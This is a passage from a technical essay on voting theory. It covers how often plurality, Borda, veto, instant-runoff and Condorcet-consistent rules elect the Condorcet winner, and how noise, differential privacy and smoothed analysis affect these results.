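|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.757 | 0.882 |
| Veto | 0.757 | 0.630 |
| Borda | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Instant-runoff | 0.963 | 0.969 |

The second column uses a different model, in which every division of the electorate among the six rankings is equally likely. The instant-runoff row follows from the probabilities that Kamwa (2019) calculated for rules with a runoff in *On the Likelihood of the Borda Effect*.

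Kamwa's figures also confirm the others. With three candidates, the probability that a rule's winner loses to at least one rival is one minus the product of the probability that a Condorcet winner exists and the rule's efficiency. This is 1 - 0.912 × 0.757 = 0.309 for plurality and 0.178 for Borda. Both values match Kamwa's table. The table labels these as cases where the winner loses to exactly one rival, but the formula also counts cases where the winner loses to both.

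Borda selects the Condorcet winner more often than plurality because its points follow the pairwise contests more closely. Under impartial culture with three candidates, the correlation between A's lead over B in points and her pairwise margin over B is 0.94 for Borda and 0.82 for plurality or veto. Gehrlein and Valognes proved in *Condorcet Efficiency* that, in this setting, Borda has the highest limiting efficiency of any positional scoring rule, and that plurality and veto have the same limiting efficiency.

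They also allowed voters to be indifferent between two of the three candidates. If every voter has such a preference and all of these preferences are equally likely, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists and Borda elects her tends to one. If these voters must break their ties at random, the electorate follows impartial culture again. The probability of a Condorcet winner then drops to 0.912 and Borda's efficiency to 0.901. A ballot that requires a full ranking can therefore add noise, which matters here because there is no expected margin to offset it.

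### Why these limits don't describe large elections in general

These figures are limits as n tends to infinity, but they describe an electorate with no expected winner, so they don't measure how each rule performs in large elections generally. Under impartial culture, any ballot Condorcet winner arises by chance, however large the electorate. With a million voters, a typical head-to-head lead is about 800 votes.

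With fixed margins, a rule's efficiency usually tends to one or to zero, depending on which candidate the rule selects at the expected profile. In the running example, Borda's efficiency tends to one and plurality's to zero, far from their impartial-culture limits of 0.901 and 0.757. Even an expected margin of 0.01 gives c = 10 with a million voters, which is far outside the range where impartial culture is a useful guide.

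The figures for impartial anonymous culture have a different meaning. Most divisions of the electorate have clear margins, so plurality's 0.882 is essentially the share of possible electorates with a Condorcet winner in which plurality elects her. Adding voters would not change the result in those electorates or in the ones where plurality fails. The choice of model changes veto's figure from 0.757 to 0.630. How the rules do on real ballots is a separate, empirical question.

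Gehrlein and Lepelley's own application shows how easily the limits mislead. They suppose that each voter turns out independently with the same probability, and compare the result with the Condorcet winner of the whole electorate. At 40% turnout, Borda elects that candidate only 61% of the time and plurality 56%. They call this efficiency disappointing and note that turnout in the 2014 American elections was 36.7%.

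In the running example with a million voters, random turnout of 40% leaves 400,000 ballots and a c of 126 for B against A. Random abstention on that scale would do no harm, and only abstention that depends on voters' preferences would change the expected result. But with impartial culture, the full electorate's margins are of the order of 1/√n, and leaving out a random 60% of voters creates errors of the same order.

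### Re-randomising some of the votes

A related line of work asks how often a little extra noise changes the winner. Take ballots drawn under impartial culture, and replace each one, with a small probability q, by a new random ballot. The noise stability of a rule is the probability that the winner stays the same. For majority rule with two candidates, it tends to

1/2 + arcsin(1 - q)/π.

Replacing 1% of the votes (q = 0.01) changes the winner in 4.5% of elections, and replacing 10% changes it in 14.4%. In the limit of a large electorate, these percentages don't depend on its size, because the winner's lead and the change in the margin caused by the replaced votes both grow as √n. For small q that change is proportional to √q, which is why replacing 1% of the votes changes the winner in more than 1% of elections.

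If each candidate has the same chance of winning and no single voter has much influence, majority rule is the most stable rule for two candidates. For three or more, the corresponding conjecture for plurality is only partly proved. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, also requires that a rule never elect a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses to every rival. Plurality fails this requirement, and Heilman conjectures that Borda is the most stable of the rules that meet it.

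Heilman showed that the plurality conjecture implies the Borda one, because the two rules have the same stability in the limit. The Borda conjecture therefore holds for three candidates when the noise is heavy enough that the noisy votes are nearly unrelated to the original ones. He has no guess about which Condorcet-consistent rule is the most stable.

His simulations with three candidates estimate how often the outcome changes.

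| Rule | q = 0.01 | q = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.066 | 0.209 |
| Borda | 0.066 | 0.214 |
| Kemeny | 0.071 | 0.215 |
| Instant-runoff | 0.078 | 0.225 |
| Ranked pairs | 0.096 | 0.243 |
| Copeland | 0.117 | 0.243 |

With three candidates, Kemeny and ranked pairs both resolve a cycle by ignoring its closest contest, so they elect the same candidate unless there is a tie. The gap between 0.071 and 0.096 must therefore come from ties or details of the simulation. Copeland's high figure at q = 0.01 is easier to explain, because a cycle among three candidates gives each of them one win and the tie-break decides the result.

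A rule can also be stable without being accurate. A dictatorship is more stable than any of these rules, and electing the loser of a two-candidate majority vote is exactly as stable as electing the winner. In these simulations, plurality is at least as stable as Borda but elects the Condorcet winner much less often.

### Noise that protects ballot secrecy

Sometimes noise is added deliberately to protect individuals' privacy. Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics, requires that changing one person's data change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^η, where a smaller η means more privacy. In *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*, Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026) asked how large the margin of victory, counted in ballots, must be for an election's winner to survive the noise that this requires.

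The answer depends on who adds the noise. If a trusted authority sees the true ballots, it can choose the published result at random with heavily weighted odds. The true winner gets a weight of 1 and every other result a weight of e^(-ηV/2), where V is the margin of victory. To publish the true winner with a risk of error of at most ε, a margin of

(2/η) · ln((m + 1)/ε) + 1

ballots is enough. With five candidates, η = 1 and a risk of 1%, that is 14 ballots for an electorate of any size. Any private method needs a margin that grows as ln m for all the rules they studied, so this one is close to the best possible. For instant-runoff voting, however, they proved that no efficient algorithm can match it under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

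If voters trust nobody with their ballots, each has to randomise her own before sending it, and the required margin then grows at least as fast as √n. In a simple scheme for two candidates with η = 1, for example, each voter reports her true choice with probability 73% and the other candidate with probability 27%. This is uniform noise with q = 0.54, so it shrinks the expected margin to 46% of its true size. Among a million voters, a candidate then needs a true lead of about 4,500 votes to win the noisy count 99% of the time.

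More candidates require a larger margin, because a ballot that reveals more needs more noise to hide it. If every voter reports once, finding a Condorcet winner requires a margin of about m√n, up to logarithmic factors. Hillebrand and colleagues reduce this to √(mn) with a knockout tournament, in which voters answer only about the pairs still in play, followed by a check that the survivor beats everyone. Asking voters repeatedly helps instant-runoff even more when there are many candidates. A single report has to cover every set of candidates that might remain, and their method then requires a margin that grows as 2^(m/2)·√n. Asking again after each elimination reduces this to m²√n.

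These requirements matter only for close elections, because when the expected margin is fixed, the lead eventually exceeds them as the electorate grows. Under impartial culture, the noise a trusted authority adds for privacy affects only elections decided by a handful of votes, which become rare as the electorate grows. But when voters randomise their own ballots with η = 1, the published winner of a two-candidate race matches the true winner only about 65% of the time, however many people vote.

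## Do rules that are not based on pairwise contests choose the same candidate?

When the expected margins are fixed and the electorate grows, a rule becomes almost certain to elect the candidate it elects on the expected profile. Copeland, minimax, Kemeny, Schulze and ranked pairs always elect the expected Condorcet winner on that profile. Plurality, instant-runoff, Borda and veto sometimes elect someone else, and the expected Condorcet winner's chance of winning then falls to zero.

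### Why the expected profile decides

With three candidates, a profile lists the share of votes for each of the six possible rankings. The profiles in which A and B tie on first places form a flat surface in the space of all profiles, because the tie is a linear equation in the shares. The same is true of profiles in which they tie in their pairwise contest or in Borda points. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) showed in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* that almost every common rule can be described by a finite set of such surfaces, which divide the space into regions with one winner each.

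An expected profile inside a region has some room around it. If the share of every ranking on the ballots is within a small enough distance ε of its expected share, the ballots lie in the same region and the same candidate wins. Durand uses Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to limit the probability that at least one share misses by ε or more. With m candidates, it is at most

2 · m! · exp(-2ε²n),

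so the chance of a different winner falls exponentially with the number of voters.

This bound covers every rule of this kind, but it requires more voters than necessary. In the running example, A has 40% of the first places and C has 35%. Each figure is the sum of two rankings' shares, so A stays ahead as long as every share is within 0.0125 of its expected value. The bound requires about 22,700 voters to make that 99% certain. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the gap between A and C shows that about 3,700 voters are enough for A to stay ahead with the same certainty.

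Rules that don't divide the space in this way can behave very differently. Mossel and his co-authors invent one that gives each candidate a number, adds up the numbers of the candidates ranked first on the ballots, and elects the candidate whose number is the remainder after dividing the sum by m. Any single voter can then elect anyone she likes by changing her first choice, so the expected profile doesn't help predict the winner, however large the electorate. Nobody would use that rule, but Dodgson's rule is a serious proposal that also falls outside the theorem. It elects the candidate who could become the Condorcet winner with the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots, and multiplying every group of voters by the same number can change its winner. It still elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, since a candidate who already beats everyone needs no swaps.

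If the expected profile lies on a boundary between two outcomes, the winner remains uncertain, as in the elections with expected margins of zero. Impartial culture is the extreme case because its expected profile lies on every candidate's boundary.

Even when the population is on a boundary, the Condorcet winner's chance of being elected can tend to zero. Suppose 2.5% of the population in the running example switches from A-B-C to C-B-A, so that A and C each have 37.5% of the first places. In a large electorate, plurality then elects each of them about half the time. B beats both rivals by 0.25, but her chance of winning still tends to zero because she has only 25% of the first places.

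### Four rules on one electorate

In the original version of the example, with 40% A-B-C, 35% C-B-A, 15% B-A-C and 10% B-C-A, B is the expected Condorcet winner.

Plurality elects A, with 40% of the first places to C's 35% and B's 25%. To see how quickly B's chances vanish, score each ballot +1 if it ranks A first, -1 if it ranks B first and 0 if it ranks C first. The expected score is 0.15, and B can win only if the total is zero or less. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of that is at most

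exp(-n · 0.15²/2) = exp(-0.01125n),

which is about 0.00001 with 1,000 voters. The true probability is even lower, at most a few in a billion. It is also nearly certain that B beats both rivals on the same 1,000 ballots. The ballots therefore contain the evidence that the majority prefers B, and plurality discards it.

The 2024 paper *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* traces plurality's trouble to the rule ignoring what voters think of every candidate except their favourite. A Condorcet winner can have almost no first-place votes. Boutilier's lecture slides for a University of Toronto course give an example with 1,000 voters, of whom 499 rank A-B-C, 498 rank C-B-A and three rank B-C-A. B beats A by 501 to 499 and C by 502 to 498. Plurality gives B three votes, the same number she would get if the other 997 voters all ranked her last.

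Instant-runoff uses the lower places on a ballot only after it has eliminated a candidate. In the running example, it eliminates B in the first round. The 15% of voters who rank B first and A second then move to A, the 10% who rank B first and C second move to C, and A wins by 55 to 45. B loses only because she doesn't reach the final, where she would have beaten either rival. To survive the first round, she has to catch A or C in first places, which has probability at most exp(-0.005n) + exp(-0.01125n). This bound is 0.7% with 1,000 voters and about one in 70 billion with 5,000.

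Borda elects B, who gets 125 points for every 100 voters, to A's 95 and C's 80. Veto also elects B, because no voter ranks her last.

Durand defines a Super Condorcet Winner as a candidate who, in every group of k candidates that includes her, is the favourite of more than 1/k of the voters. For k = 2, this is the ordinary Condorcet condition, so she is also the Condorcet winner. Instant-runoff always elects her, because her first-place count is above the average in each round and so is never the lowest. B is not a Super Condorcet Winner, because only 25% of voters rank B first among all three candidates, which is less than a third.

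If the expected profile has a Super Condorcet Winner, a sufficient number of voters is also easy to calculate. Let δ be the smallest amount by which her expected share exceeds 1/k in any subset of k ≥ 2 candidates that includes her. With m candidates, there are 2^(m-1) - 1 such subsets. For n voters, Hoeffding's inequality limits the risk that her share falls to 1/k or below in each subset to exp(-2nδ²). With five candidates and δ = 0.02, about 9,100 voters limit the total risk to about 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a candidate can still win if she falls below the average only in subsets that the count never reaches.

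### Borda scores as sums of margins

Borda seems to ignore pairwise contests, but its scores are made of them. On any ballot, a candidate's Borda points equal the number of rivals ranked below her. The expected share of voters who rank c above x is (1 + μ(c,x))/2. Adding this up over all m - 1 rivals gives c's expected score per voter:

(m - 1)/2 + ½ · (sum of c's expected margins over her rivals).

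In the running example, B's score is 1 + ½(0.20 + 0.30) = 1.25. A loses to B by 0.20 and beats C by 0.10, so A's score is 1 + ½(-0.20 + 0.10) = 0.95. C's score is 0.80.

The term (m - 1)/2 is the average score, because each candidate's margin over another cancels with the other's margin over her. A Condorcet winner has only positive margins, so she always scores above the average, while a Condorcet loser has only negative margins, so she always scores below it and can never win. Plurality can elect a Condorcet loser, as Lahiri (2023) notes in *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules*. For example, it elects A if the population is 40% A-B-C, 30% B-C-A and 30% C-B-A, although 60% of voters prefer both B and C to A. According to *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026), Borda is the only positional scoring rule that never elects a Condorcet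 loser.

Scoring above the average is not the same as scoring highest, however. Suppose that 60% of voters rank A-B-C and 40% rank B-C-A. A is the expected Condorcet winner, with a margin of 0.20 over each rival, and is the first choice of a clear majority. The expected scores are:

| Candidate | Margins over the other two | Borda score per voter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 over B, 0.20 over C | 1.2 |
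| B | -0.20 over A, 1.00 over C | 1.4 |
| C | -0.20 over A, -1.00 over B | 0.4 |

Borda elects B because every voter prefers B to C, while 40% of voters rank A below C. The rule therefore fails to find the Condorcet winner, and a larger electorate makes the failure more certain. With 1,000 voters, A is the ballot Condorcet winner with probability above 99.9999%, but Borda elects A with probability at most 0.014%. A defender of Borda might still say that B is the better compromise, since no voter ranks B last.

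### When Borda and the majority agree

The margin formula also shows when this cannot happen. The expected lead of c over a rival x in Borda points per voter is

μ(c,x) + ½ · Σ [μ(c,z) - μ(x,z)],

where the sum runs over every third candidate z. The head-to-head margin counts in full, because it raises one score and lowers the other. The contests with third candidates count half. In the 60-40 example, A's lead over B is 0.20 + ½(0.20 - 1.00) = -0.20.

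If c is the expected Condorcet winner and does at least as well as each rival against every third candidate, no term in the sum is negative and c's lead is positive, so Borda elects c with high probability. B meets this condition in the running example. Her margin over C is 0.30, compared with A's 0.10, and her margin over A is 0.20, compared with C's -0.10. Electorates built around one shared ranking usually meet it too. In the earlier Mallows example, A's expected margin over C is 0.52 and B's is 0.33.

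Baharad and Nitzan (2003), in *The Borda rule, Condorcet consistency and Condorcet stability*, found a guarantee that needs no information about third candidates. Compare c with one rival x, and let s be the share of voters who rank c above x. Each of these voters gives c at least one point more than x. Each of the others gives x at most m - 1 points more than c. Per voter, c therefore leads x by at least

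s - (1 - s)(m - 1) = ms - (m - 1),

which is positive when s is greater than (m - 1)/m. A candidate whose share is above this threshold in every contest wins under Borda. At exactly the threshold, she may have to share first place.

| Candidates | Share needed in every contest | Equivalent margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.80 |

No lower threshold would work. Suppose there are ten candidates and 89% of voters rank A first and B second, while the other 11% rank B first and A last. A gets an average of 0.89 × 9 = 8.01 points per voter, and B gets 0.89 × 8 + 0.11 × 9 = 8.11, so Borda elects B even though 89% of voters rank A first. The other eight candidates have no chance of winning, but their presence lets the minority rank B nine places above A, while the majority ranks A only one place above B.

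Majority cycles become impossible at the same threshold, a result that Baharad and Nitzan credit to Zalman Usiskin (1964). Elections with many candidates rarely produce majorities this large, so the threshold is mostly useful as a worst case. In the running example, B wins under Borda with shares of only 60% and 65%.

### No set of points always works

Borda and veto elect the Condorcet winner in the running example but not in the 60-40 example. Plurality does the reverse. A compromise between these rules might elect her in both.

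With three candidates, any positional scoring rule is equivalent to giving one point for first place, s points for second and none for last, with s between 0 and 1. Plurality has s = 0, Borda has s = ½ and veto has s = 1. In the running example, A scores 0.40 + 0.15s and B scores 0.25 + 0.75s, so the rule elects B when s is above 0.25. In the 60-40 example, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.40 + 0.60s, so the rule elects A when s is below one third. A rule with s = 0.3 therefore elects the Condorcet winner in both examples.

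But other electorates defeat every choice of s at the same time. Fishburn (1974), in *Paradoxes of voting*, included this among five paradoxes: a candidate who loses to the Condorcet winner can beat her under every points system that gives more for a higher place than for a lower one. Boutilier's slides have a small example, with seven voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A-B-C |
| 2 | B-C-A |
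| 1 | B-A-C |
| 1 | C-A-B |

A beats both B and C by 4 to 3. A and B each have three first places, but B has three second places and one last place, while A has two of each. B's total is therefore higher than A's by the difference in points between a second place and a last place, so B scores higher than A under every rule that gives more points for second place than for last. Under Borda, B wins by 9 points to 8.

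Plurality escapes in this example, but only with a tie between A and B. In a large electorate with these expected shares, it would elect the Condorcet winner about half the time. A slightly different population removes even that exception:

| Share of the population | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | A-B-C |
| 33% | B-A-C |
| 15% | B-C-A |
| 12% | C-A-B |

A beats B by 52 to 48 and C by 73 to 27. But B has the most first places (48%, against 40% for A) and the fewest last places (12%, against 15% for A), so it wins under every positional scoring rule for three candidates, including plurality and veto. With 20,000 voters, the probability that A is the ballot Condorcet winner and all of these rules elect B is above 99.98%.

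Positional rules fail here because they count how far apart two candidates are on a ballot. Most voters on both sides rank A and B next to each other. But 15% of voters rank B above C and C above A, while nobody ranks A above C and C above B. The ballots of that 15% count for more under any points system, enough to outweigh A's majority of four percentage points over B.

Instant-runoff gets this one right. It eliminates C, whose voters prefer A to B, and A wins by 52 to 48. Here are the winners in all three electorates:

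| Rule | Running example | 60-40 example | Last example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | A | B |
| Instant-runoff | A | A | A |
| Borda | B | B | B |
| Veto | B | B | B |
| Expected Condorcet winner | B | A | A |

Instant-runoff does best in these three examples, but they were hand-picked and don't show how often each rule fails in practice. Whether adding noise to the votes can make the failing rules choose the Condorcet winner depends on the kind of noise.

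### Eliminating candidates by their Borda scores

The simplest way to make Borda always elect the Condorcet winner is to check for one first. Black's rule, one of the rules Durand compares, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. A less obvious method, which Edward Nanson proposed in 1882, uses only Borda scores. It eliminates every candidate whose score is at or below the average, recalculates the scores among the remaining candidates, and repeats until one is left.

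This works because the Condorcet winner always scores above the average. Removing other candidates doesn't change her margins over those who stay, so she remains the Condorcet winner in every round and is never eliminated. In the 60-40 example, the average score is 1 and only C, with 0.4, is below it. Once C is removed, A beats B by 60 to 40.

In a population of 60% B-A-C, 30% A-C-B and 10% B-C-A, the Borda scores are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, exactly as in the 60-40 example. But B now beats both A and C by 70 to 30, so B is the Condorcet winner. No rule that uses only the Borda totals can select the Condorcet winner in both cases. Nanson's rule does so by returning to the ballots after eliminating C, and it elects A in the 60-40 example and B in this one.

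Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, study rules that use only the current Borda scores to decide whom to eliminate in each round, and that always eliminate the lowest scorers. Such a rule is Condorcet-consistent if and only if it never eliminates a candidate with an above-average score. The argument just given shows that this condition is sufficient. To show that it is necessary, they prove that any candidate with an above-average score could be the Condorcet winner. One can split the sum of her margins into small positive margins over each rival, then choose the margins among the other candidates so that every Borda score stays the same. A theorem by Debord guarantees that some set of ballots produces these margins, once they are scaled up. A rule that eliminates her would therefore eliminate a Condorcet winner in that electorate.

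This leaves a range of acceptable rules. Baldwin's rule, from 1926, is at one end and removes only the candidate or candidates with the lowest score in each round. Nanson's rule is at the other end and removes as many as the theorem allows. The two can elect different candidates when the majority preference is cyclic, but both elect the ballot Condorcet winner when there is one, so the earlier formula for Condorcet-consistent rules applies to both.

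Eliminating candidates in rounds does not guarantee that the Condorcet winner is chosen. In the running example, instant-runoff removes B, the Condorcet winner, in the first round. Goto and Nakada credit John Smith with proving in 1973 that Borda's is the only points system for which elimination by score guarantees Condorcet consistency. Under any other points system, scores are not sums of pairwise margins, so for some electorates the Condorcet winner comes last and is eliminated.

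Both rules have been used in elections, notably at the University of Melbourne and in Marquette, Michigan. Marquette repealed its ordinance in 1933 because of the complexity of the count.

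## Does random noise repair a rule that can miss the majority winner?

In the running example, plurality and instant-runoff both elect A although B is the Condorcet winner. Uniform noise doesn't change that at any level below q = 1. It pulls all the first-place shares towards one third in the same proportion, so A still has the largest share and B the smallest. B also remains the expected Condorcet winner.

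Mallows noise around each voter's own ranking works differently. With three candidates, a voter's first, second and third choices end up on top of her ballot with probabilities in the ratio 1 : φ : φ². B is the second choice of 75% of the voters, so B gains many first places. B's expected margins over A and C stay positive for every φ below 1, but the expected first places change:

| φ | A first | B first | C first | Plurality elects | Instant-runoff elects |
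|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | A | A |
| 0.1 | 37.8% | 29.3% | 32.9% | A | A |
| 0.25 | 35.5% | 33.3% | 31.2% | A | B |
| 0.5 | 33.6% | 35.7% | 30.7% | B | B |

Instant-runoff switches to B at φ = 0.18, where B overtakes C, and plurality switches at φ = 1/3, where B overtakes A. So enough noise of the right kind repairs both rules in this election.

The repair doesn't carry over to other electorates. Counting first places on the noisy ballots is equivalent, on average, to giving s = φ/(1 + φ) points for second place on the original ones. Noise therefore moves plurality partway towards Borda, which has s = ½. If 46% of voters rank A-B-C, 44% rank C-B-A and 10% rank B-A-C, B beats A by 0.08 and C by 0.12. At φ = 0.5, B is still the expected Condorcet winner, with margins of 0.027 and 0.059, but has 31.4% of the first places to A's 35.4%. With 20,000 voters, plurality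 fails to elect B with probability above 99.9%. The same construction works for every φ below 1 if the B-A-C group is small enough.

### Letting an adversary choose the voters

Theorists use smoothed analysis, a method from computer science, to test whether noise repairs a rule in general and not just in one election. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng invented it to explain why the simplex algorithm, a standard method for optimisation problems, is fast in practice although some contrived inputs make it extremely slow. They showed that adding a little random noise to those inputs typically makes the algorithm fast. A voting rule's failures might likewise occur only in contrived elections.

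In the version that Xia uses, an imaginary adversary picks a probability distribution over rankings for each voter from a fixed menu. With three candidates, the menu might contain six Mallows distributions with φ = 0.5, one centered on each possible ranking. The adversary can assign distributions in any pattern, such as giving similar ones to similar voters. Each voter then draws a ballot independently. The rule's score is the probability that it respects the Condorcet criterion on those ballots when the adversary picks the distributions that make this probability as low as possible. Every distribution on the menu must give every ranking at least some fixed positive probability, since otherwise the adversary could choose the ballots directly.

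A rule counts as satisfying the Condorcet criterion on any profile with no Condorcet winner, because there is no such candidate to elect. The criterion refers to the ballot Condorcet winner, so a rule can satisfy it even if noise has distorted the voters' preferences.

As the electorate grows, the ballots approach the expected profile, which here is the average of the distributions that the adversary chose. The adversary can choose any mixture of the available distributions, including mixtures on which a rule does worse than on any of the distributions alone. Suppose there are two types of voter. One type votes A-B-C with probability 80% and B-C-A with probability 20%. The other votes C-B-A with probability 70% and B-A-C with probability 30%. If all voters are of one type, plurality does well because it elects the candidate with a majority of first places, A for the first type and C for the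 second. An even split between the types gives the running example, where plurality fails. Adding uniform noise with q = 0.5 to every ballot gives each ranking a positive probability, but with 5,000 voters the chance that plurality respects the criterion is still less than one in a million.

### Positional scoring rules

Xia worked out the worst-case probability for every positional scoring rule, any fixed number m of candidates, and any electorate of at least 8m + 49 voters. The result depends only on which expected profiles the adversary can reach.

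| Expected profiles within reach | Worst-case probability of respecting the criterion |
|---|---|
| In every one, either each candidate loses some contest, or exactly one candidate loses none and the rule elects her alone | Tends to one exponentially fast |
| At least one has a Condorcet winner whom the rule does not elect | Tends to zero exponentially fast |
| None of that kind, but at least one has two candidates who tie with each other, beat everyone else and both lose the election | Tends to zero like 1/√n if n is even, and exponentially fast if n is odd |
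| Anything else | Stays between two constants that are above zero and below one |

The conditions in the top row leave some room for error around every reachable profile. Small changes to the ballots don't affect the results if one candidate wins her head-to-head contests and the election, and they don't produce a Condorcet winner if every candidate loses some contest by a clear margin. An adversary who must use the same Mallows distribution around A-B-C for every voter meets these conditions, because A then wins under every positional scoring rule.

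In the second row, the room for error makes the rule fail, because the adversary aims at the bad profile and the ballots land close enough to it. The exponential rates in both rows come from the same kind of calculation as the earlier formula for electorate size.

The odd and even cases differ because of exact ties. Suppose 30% of voters rank A-B-C, 30% B-A-C, 20% C-A-B and 20% C-B-A, with a little uniform noise added. A and B tie in expectation, both beat C, and C has the most first places. With 10,001 voters, A and B cannot tie exactly, so one of them is almost certainly the Condorcet winner and plurality almost certainly elects C. With an even number n of voters, the chance of an exact tie between A and B is about 0.8/√n, or 0.8% for 10,000 voters. If they tie, there is no Condorcet winner for plurality to miss.

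The last row covers profiles on a boundary, where random variation puts a fixed share of elections on the wrong side. Under impartial culture, for example, the limits given earlier for three candidates imply that plurality satisfies the criterion in about 78% of large elections, if those with no Condorcet winner count as satisfying it.

The probability does not tend to one slowly in any row. This is because any reachable profile that touches the set of failures touches a solid region of it, and a constant share of the random ballots falls inside that region.

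The theorem also implies that Mallows noise does not repair any positional scoring rule in the worst case. If the menu has one Mallows distribution around each ranking, all with the same φ below 1, then mixing them equally gives the uniform distribution, and other mixtures give every profile close enough to uniform. Some of these profiles make the rule miss the Condorcet winner. Diluting any profile where the rule fails with 99% uniform ballots shrinks all the margins and gaps in points to 1% of their size but keeps their signs, so the rule still fails. Further dilution brings the profile as close to uniform as needed. The adversary can therefore always reach a failure, and the worst-case probability of electing the Condorcet winner tends to zero as the electorate grows. Heavier noise makes the gaps smaller, so it takes a larger electorate to make failure nearly certain.

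### Instant-runoff and other elimination rules

Xia proved a similar theorem for rules that repeatedly score the candidates and eliminate the lowest-scoring one. The result depends on whether a rule's scoring can give the Condorcet winner the lowest score in some round.

A Condorcet winner can have the lowest score exactly when the same scoring system can elect a Condorcet loser. If we take the same large number of copies of every possible ranking and remove the ballots actually cast, the remaining ballots have the opposite margins and the opposite differences in points. A Condorcet winner with the lowest score therefore becomes a Condorcet loser with the highest. Borda never elects a Condorcet loser, so Baldwin's rule, which eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score in each round, satisfies the Condorcet criterion with probability exactly one, whatever the adversary does.

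Instant-runoff uses plurality, which can elect a Condorcet loser with three or more candidates but not with two. Its worst-case probability therefore tends to one exponentially fast if, in every reachable expected profile, each candidate who loses no head-to-head contest is sure to reach the final two. Otherwise, it tends to zero under the same conditions as for positional scoring rules, and in the remaining cases it stays strictly between zero and one. Under impartial culture with three candidates, the probability is about 97%.

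In the earlier example with 40% A-B-C, 33% B-A-C, 15% B-C-A and 12% C-A-B, instant-runoff elects the Condorcet winner and every positional scoring rule misses her. If every voter draws a ranking from this mixture, plus some uniform noise, the probability of satisfying the Condorcet criterion tends to one for instant-runoff and to zero for the positional rules as the electorate grows. But an adversary who can also choose the running example can make instant-runoff fail.

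### Failures that fill a region

Xia's proof translates the criterion into systems of linear inequalities and measures how many dimensions each system's solutions fill. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, by Bailey Flanigan, Daniel Halpern and Alexandros Psomas, gives a shorter proof of the negative result. It uses a slightly narrower model than Xia's, in which an adversary picks a starting profile and the same kind of noise then acts on every ballot, centred on that voter's ranking.

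They first show that light noise leaves the profile almost where it was. Suppose each ballot changes with probability at most ε/2. Because the changes are independent, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the share of changed ballots reaches ε with probability at most

exp(-ε²n/2).

(The printed lemma lacks the minus sign.) The bound holds for every starting profile.

Next, they look for a profile on which the rule fails and would still fail after any change to a small share of the ballots. If one exists, the adversary can choose it, and the noise will almost never change enough ballots to stop the failure. In the running example, B can't catch both A and C in first places unless at least one ballot in twelve changes, and B remains the Condorcet winner until one in ten does. Plurality therefore still fails after any change to less than a twelfth of the ballots. If each ballot changes with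 probability at most 1/24, the failure persists with probability at least 1 - exp(-n/288), which is above 99.9% with 2,000 voters.

The argument is simple but very conservative. A 1/24 chance that a ballot changes corresponds to Mallows noise with φ of about 0.02, but plurality continues to fail up to φ = 1/3. The argument covers the worst case, in which every changed ballot helps B, while real noise also moves ballots the other way.

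Flanigan and colleagues find such failures for plurality and every other positional scoring rule, and they find that light noise doesn't prevent violations of other requirements either. For example, Copeland, minimax and Kemeny can still elect the same candidate in each of two groups of voters but a different candidate when the groups vote together. Majority cycles also persist. They suggest this happens because the rules are easy to interpret, and a rule that people can understand tends to treat similar profiles alike. That seems plausible, and it would mean that no sensible change to the noise would repair plurality.

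### Failures that occur only near ties

Noise does remove failures that lie on or very close to a boundary between two winners, the simplest being a tie for first place. Under plurality, the tied profiles form a surface with no thickness, while random variation typically moves the actual profile about 1/√n away from the expected one. The probability of an exact tie therefore tends to zero as the number of voters n grows, even if the adversary chooses an expected profile that is tied.

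The same argument covers elections in which a small group of voters could change the result. If the group grows more slowly than √n, the profiles where it can do so form a layer around the boundaries that is thin compared with the spread of the ballots. Noise therefore makes it very unlikely that such a group can gain by lying or not voting.

Whether noise removes a failure depends on the shape of the set of electorates where the rule fails, not on the kind of failure. For example, Copeland declares a three-way tie in the perfectly cyclic electorate described earlier, and small changes to the ballots don't break it. These ties fill a solid region, so noise doesn't get rid of them.

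Even when noise removes failures, it may do so only in an enormous electorate. The general bound on the remaining risk is proportional to 1/(p^1.5 · √n), where n is the number of voters and p is the probability of the least likely change to a ballot. If p falls by a factor of ten, keeping the same bound takes a thousand times as many voters. Under Mallows noise, p is the probability that a voter's ranking is completely reversed, and it becomes tiny as candidates are added.

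Flanigan and colleagues found that voting rules differ a great deal in how easily Mallows noise breaks their ties. Suppose there are six candidates and, before noise, every voter ranks the same two at the top. These two tie under veto because nobody ranks either last. The noise breaks the tie only if it moves one of them to the bottom of a ballot, which happens with probability at most φ⁴ per ballot. At φ = 0.1 that is one in 10,000, so with 1,000 voters the tie survives at least 90% of the time. Under plurality and Borda, swaps between neighbouring candidates can break ties, and these are much more common. If φ drops from 0.2 to 0.1, doubling the electorate is enough to keep the guarantees against ties for plurality and Borda, while the bounds for veto and minimax require 16 and 8 times as many voters, respectively.

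### How much the worst case tells us

All of these theorems fix the number of candidates and let the number of voters grow. Their constants depend on the number of possible rankings, which is 120 for five candidates and over three million for ten. With many candidates, real electorates may therefore be far too small for the theorems' limiting results to apply.

They also require independent noise, so a rumour that misleads a million people at once is outside both models.

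A worst-case probability near zero means that the rule fails for some electorate, not necessarily for a typical one. An adversary who can choose any electorate will find the solid region of failures however small it is. How often real electorates fall inside that region is an empirical question, and Xia found that plurality satisfied the Condorcet criterion in almost all of the 315 real elections he checked. Results where the worst-case probability tends to one are more useful, because they hold for every electorate.

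### The price of always electing the Condorcet winner

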